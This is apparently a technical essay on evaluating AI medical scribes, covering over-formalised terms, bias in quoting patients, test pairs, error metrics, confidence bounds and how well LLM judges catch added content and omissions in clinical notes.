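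None of the studies cited here tested such a check. The research on dizziness suggests that patients may agree too readily, since most who hadn't mentioned spinning said yes when an interviewer asked about it directly. A patient who is ill or in a hurry may agree with almost anything. "What have I got wrong?" is probably a better question than "Is that right?", because it makes a correction the expected answer.

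The plain version must also keep the note's uncertainty, which the patient-friendly radiology summaries often lost. A patient's agreement can confirm that their chest feels tight, but not that the heart is the cause.

Few clinics have time to read everything back, so the check could limit the read-back to claims where the patient's words had two plausible meanings and the choice between them would affect care. For the invented patient, those would probably be the claims about dizziness and fever.

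### Can quoting patients make them look unreliable?

A more serious objection to keeping patients' words is that clinicians sometimes use quotation marks to signal disbelief. In *Testimonial Injustice* (2021), researchers analysed 600 notes from an academic internal medicine clinic and found three features that suggested doubt:

- quotation marks, as in had a "reaction" to the medication
- judgment words, such as "claims" and "insists"
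- evidentials, which present the patient's experience as hearsay

They then used software to look for these features in 9,251 notes from the clinic, written in 2017 by 165 physicians about 3,374 patients. The odds that a note contained at least one quotation were 1.48 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and 1.22 times as high for women as for men. Notes about Black patients also had 1.25 times the odds of containing a judgment word, and they contained more evidentials. Notes about women and men did not differ on those two features.

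The study found a pattern in how physicians write, but counting quotation marks can't establish whether each one showed respect or contempt. According to *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, clinicians often learn to quote patients to include the patient's own voice in the record, but they also use quotation marks as scare quotes.

In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) left out quotations and evidentials because clinicians often use both without expressing doubt. They counted only explicit language, such as "claims", "malingering" and "poor historian", across 13 million notes. This language appeared in 0.82% of notes, and after adjustment the odds were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. The racial difference therefore doesn't depend on how one reads quotation marks.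 It is less certain whether quotations themselves harm patients, and *How Do Clinicians Use Quotations in Goals of Care Notes?* calls for research into what writers intend by them and how readers interpret them.

Selective quotation would be a poor design for a scribe. If the software kept a patient's exact words only when they were hard to translate, it would quote some patients far more than others. Quotation is already uneven in British psychiatric records. *Quoted text in the mental healthcare electronic record* found quoted text most often for people with a recent hospital stay, and more often for Black patients, although adjusting for other factors slightly weakened that difference.

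A fairer design would keep every patient's own words for every symptom, without quotation marks and in the same place, under a heading such as "In the patient's words". Readers would then probably have no reason to see any one phrase as singled out. They may still judge a patient by dialect or grammar, so somebody should test the design with clinicians before a hospital adopts it. Despite this risk, keeping the patient's words can improve models' accuracy. When Singh and colleagues let models see the patient's account beside the extracted form, the models answered 58.3% of questions correctly, compared with 53.1% from the form alone.

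### Recording the source without expressing doubt

Evidentials, the verbs that attribute a statement to the patient, are harder to avoid because the check relies on knowing who said what. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, counted "reports", "denies" and "states" as doubt language, as well as "claims". By that definition, 71% of 54,936 hospital admission notes contained doubt language. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42% of notes, and "claims" appeared in 0.3%. The adjusted odds of any doubt language were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for white patients.

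Lee and colleagues suggest more neutral versions, several of which would fail the check. They would change "the patient reports numbness for 10 hours" to "the patient had numbness for 10 hours", which removes the patient as the source. Another suggestion goes further, changing "Patient does not believe that hepatitis C is active" to "Patient does not have active hepatitis". This turns a belief into a clinical fact that only a blood test could establish.

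Both concerns are legitimate, and the layout of the note can largely address them. If the history has a single heading such as "From the patient", each line under it can be as direct as "Numbness for 10 hours". The heading shows where the information came from, so the lines don't need "reports" or "claims". For hepatitis, the note would still have to keep "believes" or give the patient's reason, because the heading alone would not make the claim safe.

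A claim can easily lose its heading when somebody copies it into a referral letter or another model summarises the record. The software should therefore store the source with each claim and show the source wherever the claim appears without its heading.

### Tests before release

The errors in commercial scribes' notes suggest what a developer should test. The cases below are invented, except for two phrases and a type of consultation from earlier sections.

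The check includes pairs of recordings that differ only in certainty or source. In one pair, the patient says "I blacked out" in one recording and "I might have blacked out" in the other. In another pair, either the patient says "My blood pressure was high at home" or a nurse reads out a high result in the clinic. A tool passes only if it handles both recordings in a pair correctly. A tool that writes "possible" everywhere would get the uncertain statement right but the definite one wrong.

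The test set should include phrases that have no correct clinical term, such as "thinking too much", "food noise" and "my head's full of cotton wool". For these, the right output keeps the patient's words. The set should also contain phrases with an exact equivalent, such as "pins and needles", to catch a tool that leaves everything untranslated.

A check could use transcripts that lack an item the template expects. For example, a telephone consultation contains no physical examination, so that section should read "not documented". Each transcript needs a matching version that does contain the item, because otherwise a tool that always writes "not documented" would get a perfect score.

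The pairs test the software that writes the note. To test the checker, a developer can plant a single error in a correct note and see whether the checker rates the altered version lower. Fox and colleagues released 500 pairs of correct and altered notes. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. None was designed specifically for over-formalised terms, but a developer could make such pairs by changing only "chest tightness" to "angina" in a correct note.

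People who know which mistakes they are looking for may write unnatural tests. To guard against this, Fox and colleagues had an author who didn't know about the planted traps write ten extra consultations. The scribes made an upheld error in 13.5% of the notes on these, compared with 18.3% of the notes on the consultations with traps. There were only 37 notes on the extra consultations, so the difference could be due to chance. Real recordings are still necessary, because the scribes did worst on the recorded British consultations.

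### What to measure

A developer needs at least three numbers, because it is easy to improve any one of them by making another worse.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claims per note | Unsupported claims left after the check ÷ number of notes |
| False-flag rate | Supported claims the check flags ÷ all supported claims |
| Rate of leaving blank | Fields left blank ÷ all fields |

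A tool that left every field blank would make no unsupported claims, so the blank rate has to distinguish fields the consultation never covered from fields it answered. Two benchmarks for extracting data from documents, both called ExtractBench, offer ways to score this. The *ExtractBench* (2026) released in July gives credit for a correct blank and penalises an invented value twice, once for being wrong and once for failing to match the expected blank. The *ExtractBench* (2026) released in February labels invented and missed values as separate kinds of error. Separate labels suit medicine better, because an invented allergy and a missing one can harm the patient in different ways.

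The rate of false flags determines whether clinicians can tolerate the check. Suppose that each note has 30 supported claims and the check wrongly flags 5% of them. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have to dismiss 30 false flags daily, or six if the rate were 1%. Automatically replacing flagged terms with plainer ones would need less attention, but it could also make a precise diagnosis vague, so clinicians should be able to see and reverse each change.

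The definition of an error also needs to be public. A second method of grouping repeated errors raised Fox and colleagues' estimate of distinct errors from about 265 to between 352 and 529. Ratings of importance can be just as unstable. In the companion paper, two leading models graded the same details without guidance and agreed only slightly better than chance (0.18 on the scale Murin used). A different pair of models with a written guide reached 0.66, but they graded a different set of items.

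Developers should measure all three rates again whenever they change the model. When Murin had models choose the main reason for each hospital admission, the small one chose a catch-all category for 44% of notes and the larger one for 26%. The larger model may have identified the reason in more notes, or guessed more often. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so we can't tell which.

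### How much does a perfect score prove?

Suppose a developer tests a scribe on 300 telephone consultations and finds no invented examinations. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chance of failure in each consultation is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent consultations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

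(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 consultations it gives 3/300, or 1%. A service with 2,000 telephone consultations a week could therefore have up to 20 invented examinations a week, even though the test found none. The developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in 1,000. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

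The bound assumes that the 300 tests are independent. If they are 30 scripts that the developer ran ten times each, the repeats of a script may all succeed or fail together, so the cautious choice is n = 30, which gives a bound of 10%. Fox and colleagues faced the same problem because notes on the same consultation share a transcript, so they calculated their margins of error by consultation.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses half of them, a clean result in 300 tests is consistent with a true rate of up to 2%.

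The bound applies only to consultations like those in the test and to the software version the developer tested. Buyers may not know which version they have. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three commercial scribes, so they could identify what they had tested only by date. If a vendor updates the model after a clean run of 300, the new version has to be tested from scratch.

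## How well do existing checks catch inferences?

Developers mostly check scribes' notes with an LLM judge, so it matters how many silent inferences a judge detects. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested judges on 495 of their 500 pairs of correct and flawed notes. The flawed note had added or altered content in 202 pairs and was missing a fact in 293.

They built eight judges by combining three choices. Every judge checked whether the transcript supported the note, and some also checked whether the note left out anything important. A judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the answers combined. All the judges used GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off.

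### Two notes or one?

The main measure was paired discrimination, which is how often a judge scores the flawed note in a pair below the correct one. If W is the number of pairs in which it does so, T the number of ties and N the number of pairs, then:

paired discrimination = (W + T/2) / N

Guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it left out a fact.

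Even the good scores overstate how useful a judge would be, because a hospital has only one version of each note and no correct version to compare it with. Suppose a judge gives the correct note 9 and the flawed one 8. It has ordered the pair correctly, but a hospital that flags notes scoring 7 or below would miss the flawed one.

The single-note results are therefore more relevant. For added or altered content, Fox and colleagues published these results for only two of the eight designs, each of which they also ran with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

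| Judge | What it checked and how it answered | Paired discrimination | Flawed notes flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Support only, yes or no | 0.875 | 84.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Support and completeness, 0–10 | 0.895 | 58.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Support only, yes or no | 0.951 | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Support and completeness, 0–10 | 0.961 | 90.9% | 2.1% |

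The GPT-5.4 judge that ordered slightly more pairs correctly caught far fewer flawed notes than the other GPT-5.4 judge when notes were shown on their own. Gemini did better on every measure, but some of the difference may come from its reasoning, which its provider doesn't allow to be turned off. The 2.7% represents three of 112 correct notes, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%.

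These encouraging figures may not apply to silent inferences. The planted errors included wrong values and reversed answers as well as invented facts and hardened diagnoses. The paper doesn't give separate rates for each type, so a judge could catch nearly every wrong dose and still miss most inferred diagnoses. In the census of commercial scribes, reviewers upheld far fewer suspected cases of hardening than of wrong doses.

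A test on errors that doctors had labelled gave a weaker result. Fox and colleagues ran the best of the eight designs on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts, some of which contain one error. With the threshold set so that the judge flagged 10% of the correct texts, it caught 51.3% of the flawed ones. MEDEC has no transcripts, so the judge could only look for statements that seemed clinically wrong. This does little to catch "angina" in a note about chest tightness, because the term is medically plausible and the only error is that nobody said it.

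### What a judge's instructions excuse

The paper also includes the prompt of a judge that Composo, Fox's company, uses commercially. This judge scored 0.886 on pairs with added or altered content and flagged 12.1% of correct notes.

Under its prompt, a finding counts as fabricated only if it is missing from the transcript and "cannot be reasonably inferred from context". But the judge must also flag "substantive over-reach", which the prompt defines as a conclusion or detail that goes beyond what the transcript supports and changes the clinical meaning.

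The hypothetical patient gets dizzy on standing, and a fall in blood pressure is a common reason, so a judge could call "orthostatic hypotension" a reasonable inference and pass it under the wording on fabrication. A judge could equally fail it under the wording on over-reach, because nobody measured the patient's blood pressure. The other three formal terms have the same problem.

| Draft | Why the prompt might excuse it | Why the prompt might flag it |
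|---|---|---|
| Orthostatic hypotension | Reasonable inference from context | States a finding nobody measured |
| Intermittent angina | "Light synthesis" that another clinician would accept | Presupposes a diagnosis |
| Depression | Paraphrase into clinical language | Turns a mood into an illness |
| Afebrile | Standard template phrasing | Replaces a doubtful memory with a finding |

In close cases, the judge should consider whether the note would give a clinician "a meaningfully different understanding of the patient" than the transcript supports. By that standard, all four terms should fail. But the prompt also describes most differences in wording as normal and requires the judge to answer no unless it can point to a specific problem. Nobody has run this judge on the four terms, so the table shows only what the judge's instructions allow.

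The prompt's worked examples are also inconsistent. In one, the judge is supposed to flag the stable angina note. In another, a patient has had knee pain for "a couple of weeks", and the doctor says it "could be a strain or early arthritis". The note records "two weeks" of pain and an assessment of "likely musculoskeletal strain vs early osteoarthritis". It changes "could be" to "likely" and "arthritis" to "osteoarthritis", a specific kind of arthritis, yet the prompt presents the note as correct and says the assessment matches what the doctor said.

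Most clinicians would probably accept that note, since osteoarthritis is the kind of arthritis the doctor most likely meant. But a judge that learns from this example may also accept similar changes where they matter more.

Rewording the prompt can help a little. The original prompt included an instruction to ignore omissions. When the researchers removed it, the judge flagged 13.1% of notes with a missing fact, down from 16.4%. When they added an instruction to report important omissions, it flagged 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of correct notes. An equally direct instruction about inference, such as "flag any finding that nobody measured", might work similarly, but the researchers didn't test one.

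### Listing the facts first

No change in wording made judges good at finding omissions. The best of the eight designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct notes, even with a threshold chosen afterwards to suit it. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of correct notes.

What worked better was to turn one open question into many narrow ones:

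1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by how much it would matter if the note lacked them.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. A further check gives the facts it marked absent a second look.
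4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct notes. For omissions graded critical, it caught 39.7%.

The final step matters because one missing fact barely changes an average. In an earlier test on a smaller set, correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on that average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same answers.

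Fox and colleagues got more detections with a single prompt, which a program had written by repeatedly revising an earlier one. The judge had to list the transcript's important facts and look for each in the note, then check every statement in the note against the transcript. They turned reasoning on, ran the prompt three times on each note, and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10. This caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the longer procedure.

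The test may favour the longer procedure, because the researchers also started with a list of facts when they built the test. A simpler method with different prompts also ranked the pairs well, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on this similarity. A physician reviewed ten disagreements between the procedure and the best of the eight judges, and agreed with the procedure every time. The physician was one of the authors, but didn't know which method had given which answer.

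Neither method kept its low false-alarm rate on notes from commercial scribes. The longer procedure flagged 22.4% of notes where the census found no error, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the census used a strict standard and could have missed real omissions. After the researchers chose a new threshold for the single prompt, it flagged 32.2% of notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others. A hospital would also have to choose a threshold using its own notes.

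### Why over-formalisation needs both checks

Replacing "dizzy when I stand up" with "orthostatic hypotension" adds a finding to the note and removes the symptom the patient reported. A judge that looks only for unsupported content might cause the finding to be deleted, leaving a note that doesn't mention dizziness.

Reviewers can find what a medical term adds by checking the note against the transcript, and what it loses by checking a list of the patient's statements against the note. All four formal terms used for the invented patient add some meaning and lose some, so a missing symptom could lead a reviewer to the term that replaced it.

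That depends on how strictly the judge reads the note. Under the checking prompt, a fact counts as present if the note "unambiguously" implies it. A fall in blood pressure on standing doesn't always cause dizziness, so the judge should mark the dizziness as absent. A more lenient judge might treat the diagnosis as covering the symptom. Fox and colleagues also tried a longer version of the prompt, adding that a note with a confirmed diagnosis does not capture a possible one. On new consultations, it was no better at finding omissions.

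The list can also miss a substitution if the symptom still appears elsewhere in the note. For example, if the history says "angina" but the plan says "heart tracing for chest tightness", the judge would find the tightness in the plan and have no basis for flagging the history. The rule about critical facts flagged none of the 57 test notes in which the researchers had removed a fact from its main place but left a full restatement elsewhere.

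The list also can't replace a check for added content. In ten of the test pairs, one note contained an invented fact. The average-based version of the longer procedure usually scored that note above the correct one, with a paired discrimination of 0.30. Adding an invented fact doesn't make a note cover less of the list, and may make it seem to cover more.

The single prompt may avoid this problem because it checks in both directions. It scored 0.978 on pairs with added or altered content, higher than any of the eight designs. But Fox and colleagues don't report how often it flags notes with such content on their own, which a hospital would need to know.

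### Scoring entailment automatically

A smaller, specialised model can also check both directions. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, had three language models turn 500 artificial menstrual-health records into summaries for patients. They split each summary into separate claims, then used a model trained to decide whether one piece of text entails another. The score for unsupported content is:

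unsupported share = claims the record does not entail / all claims

To find omissions, they reversed the test and checked whether the summary entailed each important field in the record. The reversed test sometimes counted a valid paraphrase as an omission.

They used simpler rules for diagnoses and doubt. One rule flags a summary that names a disease missing from the record. It would catch "angina" in the invented patient's note but not "afebrile", which isn't a disease. If the patient had said "my mother had angina", the rule wouldn't flag a summary that gave the diagnosis to the patient, because the word would be in the record. The rule also counted harmless mentions of pregnancy as diagnoses, so the researchers reported a second version without them.

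When the record is uncertain, the rule for doubt checks for words such as "may", "might" and "likely". It could therefore flag "does not think they have had a fever", which expresses doubt without any of those words.

Unlike Singh and colleagues, Ayadi and colleagues had their models write summaries both with and without instructions to stay close to the evidence. Across 4,500 summaries, the instructions improved alignment with the records, especially in preserving uncertainty. This is modest evidence that such instructions help, but the models were older, such as GPT-4o, and worked from tidy records rather than speech. Ayadi and colleagues also haven't compared their scores with experts' judgements, so nobody knows how many real inferences the scores would catch.

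The instructions made the summaries harder to read and more technical, perhaps because staying close to a technical record means keeping its terms. A scribe starts from the patient's everyday words, so the same instructions might make its notes plainer.

### Checking terms and links

Choosing terms from a fixed list can work well, but only if the model has first understood the text. Xue and colleagues used a model to extract side effects from Reddit posts and then choose terms for them. Only 88% of the extracted side effects were correct, while annotators agreed with 96% of the chosen terms. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 84% of the coded side effects were right at both steps (0.88 × 0.96).

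The model did much worse with people's reasons for taking a drug. Only 58% of those it extracted from Reddit were correct, mainly because it recorded goals that annotators did not count as reasons. A list of approved terms can't correct that kind of inference, because the goal may match a term perfectly.

Links from a note to the recording, such as those in Abridge, have a similar weakness. A link from "angina" to "my chest goes tight" would lead to real speech, even though the patient's words don't include the term. None of the studies cited here measured whether such links help clinicians notice an inferred term. The closest evidence comes from the question-answering tests that Xue and colleagues ran on their data. In 81 answers from a keyword-search system, raters found that the cited evidence supported every claim about the data, but 53 of those answers (65%) had an error serious enough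 that the answer changed or missed the conclusion. Many of the questions required counting across thousands of posts, which writing a visit note does not, but the result shows that an answer can cite real evidence and still reach a wrong conclusion.

### How many alerts would be useful?

The value of a judge's alerts depends on how common the errors are as well as on how well it detects them. Suppose that 11.5% of notes contain added or altered content, which is the share of drafts in which the physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot reported a hallucination. Of 1,000 notes, 115 would have an error and 885 would not. For the yes-or-no judge with GPT-5.4:

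useful alerts = 115 × 0.840 ≈ 97

false alerts = 885 × 0.089 ≈ 79

The judge would miss 18 notes with an error, and 55% of its alerts would be useful. Silent inferences may be rarer than hallucinations in general, so the table also shows the results if only 2% of notes contained a silent inference. The 2% is an assumption because nobody has measured the true rate.

| Judge | Notes with an error | Useful alerts | False alerts | Errors missed | Share of alerts that are useful |
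|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, yes or no | 11.5% | 97 | 79 | 18 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, yes or no | 2% | 17 | 87 | 3 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, yes or no | 11.5% | 106 | 24 | 9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, yes or no | 2% | 19 | 26 | 1 | 41% |

All four rows assume that judges catch inferences as often as they caught the planted errors. If the GPT-5.4 judge caught inferences half as often, and 2% of notes contained one, it would give eight useful alerts and 87 false ones. Real notes may also produce more false alerts than the carefully corrected notes in the test. The best of the eight designs flagged 6.5% of correct test notes and 9.8% of the commercial scribes' notes with no known error.

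Clinicians may not agree on which alerts are useful. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which ten outside clinicians assessed whether a judge's flags were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get through 1,000 notes in 50 days, so 87 false alerts would be fewer than two a day. But a yes-or-no judge doesn't identify which statement is wrong, so the doctor would have to compare the whole note with the transcript. If that took 11 minutes, as each review did in Bedi and colleagues' study, the false alerts alone would take about 16 hours. An alert that showed "angina" beside "my chest goes tight now and then" might take only a few seconds to check.
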